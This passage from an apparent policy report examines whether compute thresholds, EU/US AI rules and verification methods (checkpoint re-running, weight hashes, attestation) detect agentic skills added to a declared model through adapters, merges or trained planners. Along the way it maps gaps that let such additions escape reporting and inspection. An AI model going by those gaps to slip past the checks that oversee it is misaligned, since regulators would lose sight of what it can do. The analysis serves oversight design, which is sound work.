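| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ |

The trained planner beat GPT-5 by 2.0 to 2.5 points, but its lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful because OpenAI reports 84.2% for GPT-5 there, a score that Su and colleagues could not reproduce. As the third row shows, access to stronger models, with no training, gave Qwen3-8B 80 to 85% of its total improvement. RL then added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds, largely because the untrained planner had kept passing work to GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse as a planner than alone because it handed too much work to the weaker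 GPT-5-mini.

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system that separates the planner's contribution more cleanly. Its four parts all use the same Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The planner sets a small goal and picks a tool, an executor runs the tool, a verifier judges whether the system has enough information, and a generator writes the answer. Only the planner is trained, using RL that gives every step of an attempt the same reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On GAIA's research questions, the Qwen2.5 model alone scored 3.2%, while the four-part system scored 17.2% before training and 33.1% afterwards. GPT-4o alone scored 17.3%. AgentFlow includes no large frozen model, so these results show what training a planner adds, but not whether a small planner can direct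 a much larger model.

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI tested this in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-weight model to write a complete plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker model, gives it an instruction and lists which earlier answers it may see. For example, one worker might devise an algorithm and a second might turn it into code. The reward is 0 for a plan the software cannot read, 0.5 for a readable plan with a wrong result and 1 for a correct result. Training used 960 problems and 200 rounds of GRPO.

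Across seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5, the best of its workers, averaged 74.8%. In a controlled comparison on three of those tests, the Conductor scored 61.9% and the best worker 52.3%, a lead of 9.6 points. However, the workers did far worse in that comparison than with their full reasoning budgets, which reduce the lead on the same tests to 4.3 points. A Conductor with 3 billion weights learned to pick the same workers but wrote less useful instructions, so a planner's size still matters. The tests covered mathematics, coding and science questions, and none required a long series of actions.

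Sakana AI's commercial successor does include agent tasks. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes planners that direct Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the customer sees a single model. The stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 69.2% for the best worker, and 82.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 78.2%. Most of the workers' scores come from their developers, so differences in test conditions may account for part of these gains. The faster version picks one worker for each input and scored only 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, about ten points below the best worker.

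That faster version also shows how little a trained side model may contain. A small layer added to a language model reads the model's internal values and scores each worker, without writing any text. Training changes only this layer and some scaling factors in the model. Sakana AI first trained it to predict which workers do well on which questions. The company then tested many slightly altered copies on complete tasks and combined the best ones, a method called an evolutionary strategy. The training records would therefore show an evolutionary search rather than conventional RL, but they would still include practice environments and tool calls.

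Imitation can also be enough, at least for some planning tasks. *Training the Orchestrator*, a 2026 paper, trained a small planner on recorded attempts, keeping only those that a checking program had certified as valid plans. On formal planning problems such as stacking blocks, the planner matched or beat GPT-5-mini in the same role. But in AgentFlow, imitating GPT-4o's decisions lowered average accuracy by 19.0 points. The filtering, which *Training the Orchestrator* found essential, may explain the difference, or the tasks may, since web research is much less predictable than stacking blocks.

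### Which part is the agent?

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with its harness, the program that manages what the model sees and does. By this definition, agency can't be found in one set of weights alone. A regulator still has to decide which part to examine, and experiments that replace one part at a time give some guidance.

AgentFlow tested different planners with the same workers. Average accuracy on six tests was 38.5% with the untrained planner, 44.3% with GPT-4o in its place and 55.7% with the RL-trained planner. A small planner trained in the system therefore outperformed a much larger one without that training. Su and colleagues instead kept their trained planner and gave it a set of models it had never used. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench. These scores were only slightly higher than those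 of Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest model in the new set, which had scored 19.8% and 46.0% with basic tools.

The planner thus pursues the goal by choosing the next step, detecting failures and deciding when to continue. The workers largely determine which tasks the system can do. In the train-booking example, the planner would search, compare and fill in forms, and might query the large model only to find out which of three tickets allows a change of date. The large model would answer one question at a time, as a tool does. The product would be an agent even though someone testing the large model alone could correctly conclude that it was not one.

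The evidence for this arrangement is incomplete. Most of the large workers in ToolOrchestra and Fugu were already capable agents before a planner directed them. With only open models as workers, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% in the controlled comparison, but that comparison used reasoning questions. None of these studies uses long tasks to test a small trained planner directing a large model with no agentic training. AgentFlow makes success plausible, because its workers came from a model that could answer very few GAIA questions on its own.

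Planning also remains difficult. *AgentOrch* (2026) tests whether models can write a whole workflow in advance instead of reacting to each result. Training raised average accuracy for all five models, but the best, with 27 billion weights, rose only from 26% to 36%.

### Software without training

A harness needs no training, so it is the natural comparison for a trained planner. How much it adds is disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites software repair results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with one harness and 34% with another. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) finds that the harness explains only 0.3% of the variance in success over 642 tasks, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

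The second result sounds more dramatic than it is. A task is either solved or not, so the variance of the outcome is at most 0.25. The typical difference that a harness makes is then at most

$$\sqrt{0.003\times0.25}\approx 0.027,$$

or about three percentage points, and by the same calculation the model makes a difference of up to eight. The choice of harnesses explains much of the remaining disagreement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares programs designed for coding agents, while the 34-point gap is between a coding harness and a general one. A good harness may thus add little over another good one, yet a poor fit can halve a model's score.

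Stronger models also depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o's score on software repair ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) likewise found that the advantage of an elaborate harness over a minimal one shrinks as models improve. Recent models have probably learned in training much of what harnesses used to supply. A declared model without agentic training would lack those skills, so a harness might help it more. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that software alone substantially improved how well a frozen 8-billion-weight model operates simulated apps.

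AgentFlow allows the most direct comparison between the gains from training and those from the harness and tools. On GAIA, the harness and tools added 14.0 points and training the planner added 15.9. An untrained side model can also reduce accuracy. When Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini an untrained advisor, its accuracy on tax calculations fell from 64.8% to 52.0%, and training the advisor raised it to 76.8%. Training therefore matters, but a developer can still build a weaker agent from a declared model and a program without it.

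### What the base model has to provide

Proxy tuning needs the large model's scores for possible next tokens at every step. Anyone with the weights can read these scores, but a company that offers its model only online can withhold them. Partial access may be enough for simple changes. Liu and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events using only the probabilities of its five most likely tokens.

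The models also usually need a shared vocabulary, as they do when developers transfer weights, but two methods relax this requirement. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen-based side model then improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models by up to 25.9 points on a mathematics test. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens.

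Planners and advisors need only ordinary questions and answers, so a provider cannot block them by withholding scores. The same is true of *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a small trained model and a larger frozen one take turns writing a chain of reasoning. The two exchange text, so they can come from different families and use different vocabularies.

The planner also doesn't have to be trained with the model it will direct. Asawa and colleagues moved advisors from cheap models to much stronger ones without further training. *FlowSteer* (2026) reports that its trained planner works with different worker models, and *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) adds a new worker just by testing it on a fixed set of questions. A developer could therefore train a planner before the declared model exists and connect the two later, and neither model's training record would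 mention the other.

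## What do current laws and reporting rules count?

Most laws on advanced AI use compute to determine which models they cover. Agentic training can take so little compute that adding it to a declared model seldom changes the model's legal position. European rules do count later additions, but mainly those made by the base model's developer. A proposed US ban would depend on what the finished system can do, so a developer could not avoid it by training the parts separately.

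To apply these rules to the office agent from the opening example, suppose its declared base model took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and the later RL run on office tasks took 10<sup>21</sup>, about as many as *AgentLTL*'s run on a desktop machine.

### Europe, when the original company adds the skill

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

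A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The base model in the example is above that threshold, so the Commission would already know about it.

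If the same company then runs the office training, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. It chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Attaching an adapter or merging in the trained copy would therefore not create a new model, but the company would have to update its documentation, which covers the training process and data, and keep assessing the systemic risk. On a plain reading, a side model trained from a copy of the base model would belong to the same lifecycle, while a planner from a different pre-training run would be a separate model.

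The company's own files would describe the office training, but its notification to the Commission would not. A notification gives the total compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. The office run raises the total from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.0001 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which still rounds to 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, a margin 6,000 times the compute of the office run. An official would have to ask for the documentation to learn that the model had become an agent.

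### Europe, when someone else adds it

A customer who runs the office training becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third is 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations here, and the office run used about 1/6,700 of that. The customer would have no duties as a model provider, but might still have duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the product is for.

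Turning a chatbot into an agent is arguably a significant change in capabilities, however little compute it takes, and the word "indicative" in the guidelines allows that argument. The argument is harder to make under the *General FAQ*, where the European Commission explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A regulator who wanted to apply the rules to the office agent would have to rely on the guidelines' general wording against the FAQ's numerical test.

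If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations if the original model has systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> if it does not. These are a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> thresholds. Most models in each class took more compute than its threshold, so the substitute is usually stricter than the actual limit. For example, a model that took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations has an actual limit of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about ninety times the lower substitute. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out the original figure, but even the substitute is more than thirty times the compute used in the office run.

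A modifier who exceeds the limit has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the full duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the limit at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Providers of free and open-source models have a further exemption. They need not keep technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of its training content. Most of the agents that researchers merged in the experiments described earlier came from public releases of modest size. A regulator who tried to trace the parts of a similar product might find only those summaries, or nothing if the publisher had modified an existing model and stayed below the one-third limit.

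### Compute behind merged weights

Averaging models takes almost no compute. For four models of 230 billion weights, the size of UI-TARS-2, the software performs four multiplications and three additions at each position:

$$7 \times 230 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{12}\ \text{operations}.$$

A desktop machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could do this merge in two milliseconds, not counting the time to read the files. If a rule counted only the computation used in the merge itself, no merge would reach a threshold.

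Under the European Commission's annex on counting compute, a provider that creates a model by merging or averaging weights must include the compute used to train those weights. This follows from the annex's general principle that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. For example, they must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples they later discarded. They may leave out compute used for evaluations or for failed experiments whose only result was what the researchers learned.

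The rule on merging leaves an important question open, because models that merge well almost always share a pre-training run. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a company trained four specialists from it with 10<sup>23</sup> more each. If the shared run counts once, the total for the merged model is

$$8\times10^{24} + 4\times10^{23} = 8.4\times10^{24},$$

which is below the systemic-risk threshold. If each specialist brings its full history, the total is

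$$4\times(8\times10^{24}+10^{23}) = 3.2\times10^{25},$$

which is more than three times the threshold. The first count makes more sense, since the shared run happened once and contributed its capabilities once. But the text tells providers only to include the compute used to train the combined weights, and does not mention shared ancestors.

The same question arises when a customer merges the declared model with a public specialist from the same base. Counting the specialist's full training history would put almost any such merge above the one-third limit, including a hobbyist's, while counting only its additional training would leave almost all of them below it. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. A customer could therefore argue that merging in a finished specialist adds only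 the roughly one trillion operations of the merge itself.

Providers that distill a model need not count the compute used to train the teacher models. A company that merges four agents must include the agents' training compute in its total, but it may leave that compute out if it instead trains a student to imitate them, even though the two products could have the same skills. The compute for a separately trained planner would also not enter the base model's total under the merging rule, because the two sets of weights are not combined.

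### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. The law mentions RL, the main method of agentic training, more directly than the EU rules do, but counts it only toward the total. Using 10<sup>24</sup> operations on RL for agents would add the same amount as using them on RL for mathematics.

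The base model in the example took a fifth of the compute in California's threshold, so the company would not have to publish anything about the office agent. With a larger base model, say 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the company would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model or a substantially modified version of it. The report includes the model's intended uses, so it would probably mention office work, but it need not list the training runs. A customer who added the office training would still have no duties, because the law covers developers who have themselves used enough compute to reach the threshold. SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's rule on merged weights, so it's unclear whether a merged-in specialist's training would count if someone else had done it.

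New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A student model could therefore be covered because its teacher was, which the EU's compute rule does not provide for. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments to bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. An office agent built on the example's base model would also be well below New York's threshold.

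### A ban on what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would combine a compute threshold with limits on capability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The pause would cover the base model in the example, whether or not anyone turned it into an agent.

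The proposed limits on capability would apply regardless of how much compute was used to build a system. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits also include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions.

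These tests apply to a system, so a trait would count whether it came from one training run, an adapter, a merge or a side model. In their summary, Sanders and Casar add penalties for trying to circumvent the bans, with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A company that trained forbidden abilities into separate parts and joined them later would be taking a serious risk.

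These traits probably wouldn't make the office agent illegal, because booking travel and filling in forms match none of them. A merged agent that could run machine-learning experiments might have the first trait even if each part was harmless. The bill therefore covers combined systems well, but it restricts certain dangerous abilities rather than agency in general.

Reason objects that the bill would ban even today's leading models, since its sponsors describe current models as able to automate research on smarter AI, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Both points matter for composition because someone who merges public models at home may not know what the result can do until they test it, and merely possessing it could be an offence under this bill. Companies would be checked earlier. Roll Call reports that the new department would require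 plans before development and give final approval before public release, so officials could ask about every part of a product before anyone used it.

### Fifteen per cent instead of a third

A lower threshold for modifications would bring more fine-tuning within the rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed one for the United States. A 2023 executive order there, revoked by President Trump in January 2025, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup> operations but didn't explain whether fine-tuning counted. The paper's concern was that a developer could take a model from just below a threshold and keep training it on general data. If each run stayed below the threshold, the developer could end up with the same model as a competitor who did all the training at once and had to report it.

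Counting all fine-tuning would close this loophole, but they consider that impractical. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general. In published experiments on how language models improve with scale, the error score varied by about 1% by chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. With the score falling as compute to the power 0.15, this takes

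$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15%, and would count fine-tuning towards the threshold whenever it exceeds that share in one run or in total. At the reporting threshold, 15% of the training would cost more than $15 million, so the rule would spare individuals and small organisations.

The proposal answers the loophole they describe, but it would miss the office agent. Fifteen per cent of the base model's compute is 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 3,000 times the office run. The difference is still large for small models. By the European Commission's formula for ordinary language models, training takes about

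$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

operations, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. A four-billion-weight model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as some small models have been, takes about 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. *AgentLTL*'s RL run on a model of that size would amount to about 0.13% of this.

Published details of Surge AI's training allow a similar estimate for a larger agent. As its name indicates, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token, so that is the right value for $P$. Imitating 3,000 attempts of up to 100,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. One pass of RL over the 363 tasks, with eight attempts of that length at each, adds about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, including the work of generating the attempts. The total is around 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Repeated passes and the extra work of reading long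 texts would raise it, but even a hundred times as much would be below every threshold here:

| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Averaging four models of 230 billion weights | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Surge AI's office training (rough estimate) | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| *AgentLTL*'s RL run, at the machine's peak speed | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Reporting threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> |
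| EU substitute limit for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| EU substitute limit for modifying a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| EU threshold for systemic risk; pause in the US bill | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| California and New York thresholds | 10<sup>26</sup> |

These runs are small by the standards of the largest developers, whose agentic RL may take far more compute. But those developers usually train their own base models, so Europe's lifecycle rule already covers their later training, whatever its size.

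The 15% figure misses agentic training because it is based on how well a model predicts text in general. A model can become much better at office tasks, as Surge AI's did, without becoming noticeably better at predicting web pages. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge possible exceptions in a footnote, citing a fine-tuning method that greatly improved some abilities with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute. No other percentage would work much better, because a limit low enough to include *AgentLTL* would also include a great many of the 80,000 Llama derivatives, most of which have nothing to do with agents.

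For distillation and similar ways of reusing a trained model, they recommend assuming that the developer reduced compute by a factor of up to ten. A student model trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could then count as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the EU threshold. The evidence for a factor of ten is uneven. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance, a factor of only 2.5. The larger estimates come mainly from comparing the sizes of teacher and student models, which may not perform equally well.

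### Counting every part

One remedy is to extend the EU's rule on merged weights to every kind of composition. The total for a product would be

$$C_{product} = C_0 + \sum_k \Delta C_k,$$

where $C_0$ is the shared pre-training, counted once, and each $\Delta C_k$ is the further training behind an adapter, a merged specialist or a distillation teacher. A side model with its own pre-training would bring its whole total. Such a rule would catch a developer who trained a base model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and three specialists with 10<sup>24</sup> each, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

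The main objection to the sum is that it doesn't measure agency. For the office agent it comes to 2.0001 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and no threshold could separate the agent from a harmless product with the same base. But to calculate the sum, the developer has to list the parts, and an entry such as "RL on office tasks" is more useful to a regulator than the total. A declaration for a finished product should therefore name every trained part and the kind of training it had. Companies that already have to file a declaration should include parts of any size.

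Publishers of open models could meet a lighter version of this duty by naming the base model, the added parts and the type of training in a few lines, which is much less work than fully documenting a general-purpose model. Some publishers are anonymous or live outside a regulator's jurisdiction, so the regulator can do little if they omit this information. The company that sells a product built from their models is easier to reach, so the duty to identify the parts could fall on it instead.

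### Covering families or developers

A regulator could also treat a base model and everything made from it as one family. California came close to this with SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and their derivatives, including copies with a little fine-tuning and copies "combined with other software". That last phrase would have covered a declared model with a planner or harness around it. But the bill would not have counted fine-tuning towards the threshold if the original model was below it, so a family that started small could have grown past the threshold unnoticed.

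A family rule is hardest to apply to open models. If every member of a family had the original's duties, tens of thousands of small projects would have to file paperwork that few could complete. Making the original developer responsible for every descendant would include merges it had never heard of, and its safest choice would be to stop publishing weights. The EU avoids both results by limiting its lifecycle rule to what the provider does itself. A family rule could keep that limit and still record which models derive from which, so that officials who find a dangerous ability in one would know which others to examine. This record would also help with dormant skills like Goedel-Prover-V2's tool use.

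How training is counted would matter less if laws regulated developers instead of models. SB 53 partly regulates developers: its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar rule could require a company to describe all its training and products in one filing. That filing would cover the base model, the office run and the merge, so it would not matter which run produced which skill.

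Such a rule applies only to the companies it names, but a small firm can train an adapter on a desktop machine, or merge public models without training anything. Defenders can reply that few organisations make the strongest base models. Pistillo and Villalobos found fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the end of 2024. That reply is good for models that stay on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see and control what customers add, but poor for open weights, which anybody can combine out of the developer's sight. Developer-level rules therefore suit the first half of the example, in which one company does everything, but the second half needs additional rules.

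### Sharing the duties

When one company makes the base model and another adds the agentic skill, neither can fully describe the product alone. The EU already requires the original provider to give companies that build on its model information about the model's training, capabilities and limitations, and requires a modifier above the one-third limit to document its changes. A regulator could also ask modifiers below the limit for a short version of their documentation, at least when they add tool use or training in an environment. Together with the provider's information, this documentation would describe the office agent correctly.

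The original provider may object that it cannot foresee what others will do with its model. The European Commission accepts this for large modifications and gives it as a reason for placing the duties on the modifier. A provider may also not want to reveal training details to customers who could become competitors. Both objections can be met if each company answers only for its own part and sends sensitive details to the regulator instead of the other company. Merges of several public agents, such as the four in Li, Xiong and colleagues' experiment, are harder. Such a product has several original providers, who may not know about one another, and the company that merged the agents may be the only one with a business in the regulator's territory. That company would have to collect the information about every part or leave out any part whose history it could not establish.

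### Testing the finished product

A regulator could instead require tests of the complete product, including its adapters, side models and software, which would make compute and paperwork matter less. The EU already requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it throughout its life, but doesn't require this of a customer below the one-third limit. The US bill would go further by requiring approval before an advanced system's release.

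Nobody could afford to test every derivative on Hugging Face, so a rule could require tests only for products with many users or with access to money, accounts or other computers. Most open derivatives would need no tests, including agents that people build for their own use. An office agent that a small company sold to thousands of firms would need tests even if its training had cost almost nothing.

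A deeper objection is that a test covers only the combination the developer submits. An operator can attach another adapter later, and a planner can direct a new model without retraining. Tests would therefore have to be repeated whenever the product's trained parts or available tools changed, which requires an accurate list of parts. The US bill's definition of superintelligence is harder to test for, because the words "can easily be modified" cover combinations that nobody has built yet. Testing a declared base model with a few well-known agentic adapters and planners would give a partial answer at moderate cost, but a good result would provide little evidence about a better adapter that appeared later. A tool's legal status should therefore lapse when someone adds a part that gives it agentic skill, even if the original test was honest and the base model's weights have not changed.

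## What can inspecting one declared run establish?

Rules that depend on developers' reports need some way to check those reports. Inspectors may eventually be able to confirm that a large training run took place as declared and produced a particular set of weights. This would not show what the developer did with the weights afterwards, such as attaching an adapter, merging in another model or adding a side model.

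### Three claims

A regulator who judges a product by one declared run relies on three claims:

1. The run happened as declared, with the stated code, data and settings.
2. These weights came out of it.
3. These weights, with nothing added, are what the company serves to users.

For the office agent, inspectors could repeat every step of the base model's training, arrive at the declared weights and find nothing wrong, whatever the finished product contains. If the company folded the office adapter into the weights or merged them with the trained copy, the product uses weights that the declared run did not produce. If the server loads the adapter separately, or a planner directs the model, the product includes the declared weights unchanged, but they are only part of it.

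The record of one run can also omit what came before it, as with Goedel-Prover-V2's dormant tool use. Inspectors therefore need a record of every earlier stage, back to a run that started from random weights.

### Re-running parts of the training

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues propose checking a declared run by repeating parts of it.

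Developers save checkpoints during training. An inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, runs the declared code on the data declared for that stretch, and compares the result with the later one. The two may not match exactly, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or even in two runs on the same chip, so the inspector has to know how much random variation to expect. To protect the developer's secrets, the inspector would work on computers that both sides help to secure, and would take away little more than a verdict.

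Suppose a share $f$ of the stretches does not match the declaration, and the inspector checks $n$ of them. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is about

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Checking 30 stretches out of 1,000 takes about 3% of the original compute. It finds a mismatch 96% of the time if a tenth of the stretches are wrong, but only 3% of the time if only one is. The low detection rate is a problem for a rule against agentic training, because that rule covers all of a model's training data. Baker and colleagues note that their methods suit a rule about 90% of the data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, which a small amount of computing could break. The office run used only 1/20,000 as much compute as the base model. Power meters that check whether declared work accounts for all of a data centre's computing would be unlikely to detect a run that small.

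To guard against falsified records, Baker and colleagues would also require the run to take its examples in a verifiably random order, among other tests that researchers have tried only in limited experiments. A random order requires a finished set of examples to shuffle. RL has no such set because the model generates its data during training, and its later attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could instead check how the run generates its data, but they list reliable checks on code and data among the unsolved problems.

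Agentic RL is probably even harder to repeat. An attempt may include web pages and tool results that have since changed, and a tiny rounding difference can alter one word and thereby change the rest of the attempt. The developer could save every attempt, including what each tool returned, so that inspectors would only have to repeat the weight updates. Inspectors would then need to check separately that the saved attempts came from the model as it was at that point in training.

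Inspectors would face this difficulty even if a developer honestly declared a tool. Many current models have had RL to improve their mathematics or their answers to users, and an inspector has to confirm that the RL didn't train them to do anything else.

Partial re-running is not ready for use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away. The method also requires developers to register their checkpoints and training settings, which few would do unless the law required it.

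### Fingerprints of weights

A regulator who trusts the record of a run still has to connect it to the product. The simplest way is with a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from a file. A common type, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

If the fingerprint of the weights on the server matches that of the weights from the declared run, the company has not merged an adapter or another model into them. If the fingerprints differ, the weights have changed, but the fingerprints don't show how. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the fingerprint just as merging in an agentic adapter would. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites an old point from computer security, that a fingerprint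 identifies a file without guaranteeing anything about its properties.

A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence about parts outside the file. It doesn't reveal a side model, and it reveals a separately loaded adapter only if the server fingerprints that too. Fingerprinting is a mature technique that takes little compute, but it is hard to make sure that the fingerprinted file is the one in use.

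Inspectors can also re-run a random sample of users' requests on the declared model and check whether the outputs match, as Baker and colleagues propose. An adapter, a merge or a side model that shifts each next word would usually change some of the answers. A planner would not change them, because the declared model itself answers the questions the planner sends. The check requires the company to store users' requests, which raises privacy concerns. Baker and colleagues expect storage to cost little, and think companies could also make a model's outputs repeatable at low cost.

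### Servers that vouch for what they run

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and use a key built into the hardware to sign a report of what they loaded. This is called remote attestation. NVIDIA's version for AI combines a report from the main processor with one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that attestation gives a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch.

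The software is not the same thing as the weights. For a model whose weights are secret, Imamura proposes an extra step:

1. The company serves the model with open-source software, which the processor measures and includes in its signed report.
2. That software loads the weights, computes their fingerprint and adds it to the signed evidence.
3. A regulator confirms that the software is the published version, then compares the fingerprint with the one from the declared run.

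The regulator can trust the fingerprint because anyone can read the code that computed it. The code also shows whether the server can load adapters or let another model adjust its word scores. But Imamura describes this only as an example. The working demonstration covered a security check on a short computer program, not a language model.

With this arrangement, a folded-in adapter or a merge would show up as a mismatch. A separately loaded adapter would show up only if the server fingerprints it too, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), where one fingerprint covers both the frozen base model and its adapter. That design computes the fingerprint once, at startup, so a server that switches adapters between requests would have to record each one as it loads. Imamura argues more generally that parts supplied while a system is running need separate evidence.

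A side model on the same attested server could appear in the same report, but one on another machine would not unless that machine also provided a report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit for a different kind of monitoring hardware, since verification in equipped data centres gives no information about activities in others. For a product with a planner, the most useful machine to attest is probably the one that receives the user's request, because its software has to call all the other parts. That works when the same company runs the planner and the product, but not when a customer puts their own planner in front of someone else's model.

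### Signed records of training

The same hardware can record training as it happens, so that nobody has to repeat it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that fingerprints what goes into each operation and what comes out, and has the processor sign the result. Training data is often too large to keep in protected memory, and training reads it in random order, which would change an ordinary running fingerprint. Their system therefore turns each example $d_i$, together with its position $i$ in the dataset, into a large number $h(d_i, i)$ and multiplies them all:

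$$F=\prod_i h(d_i, i) \bmod q$$

Here $q$ is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so $F$ depends on which examples the run used but not on their order.

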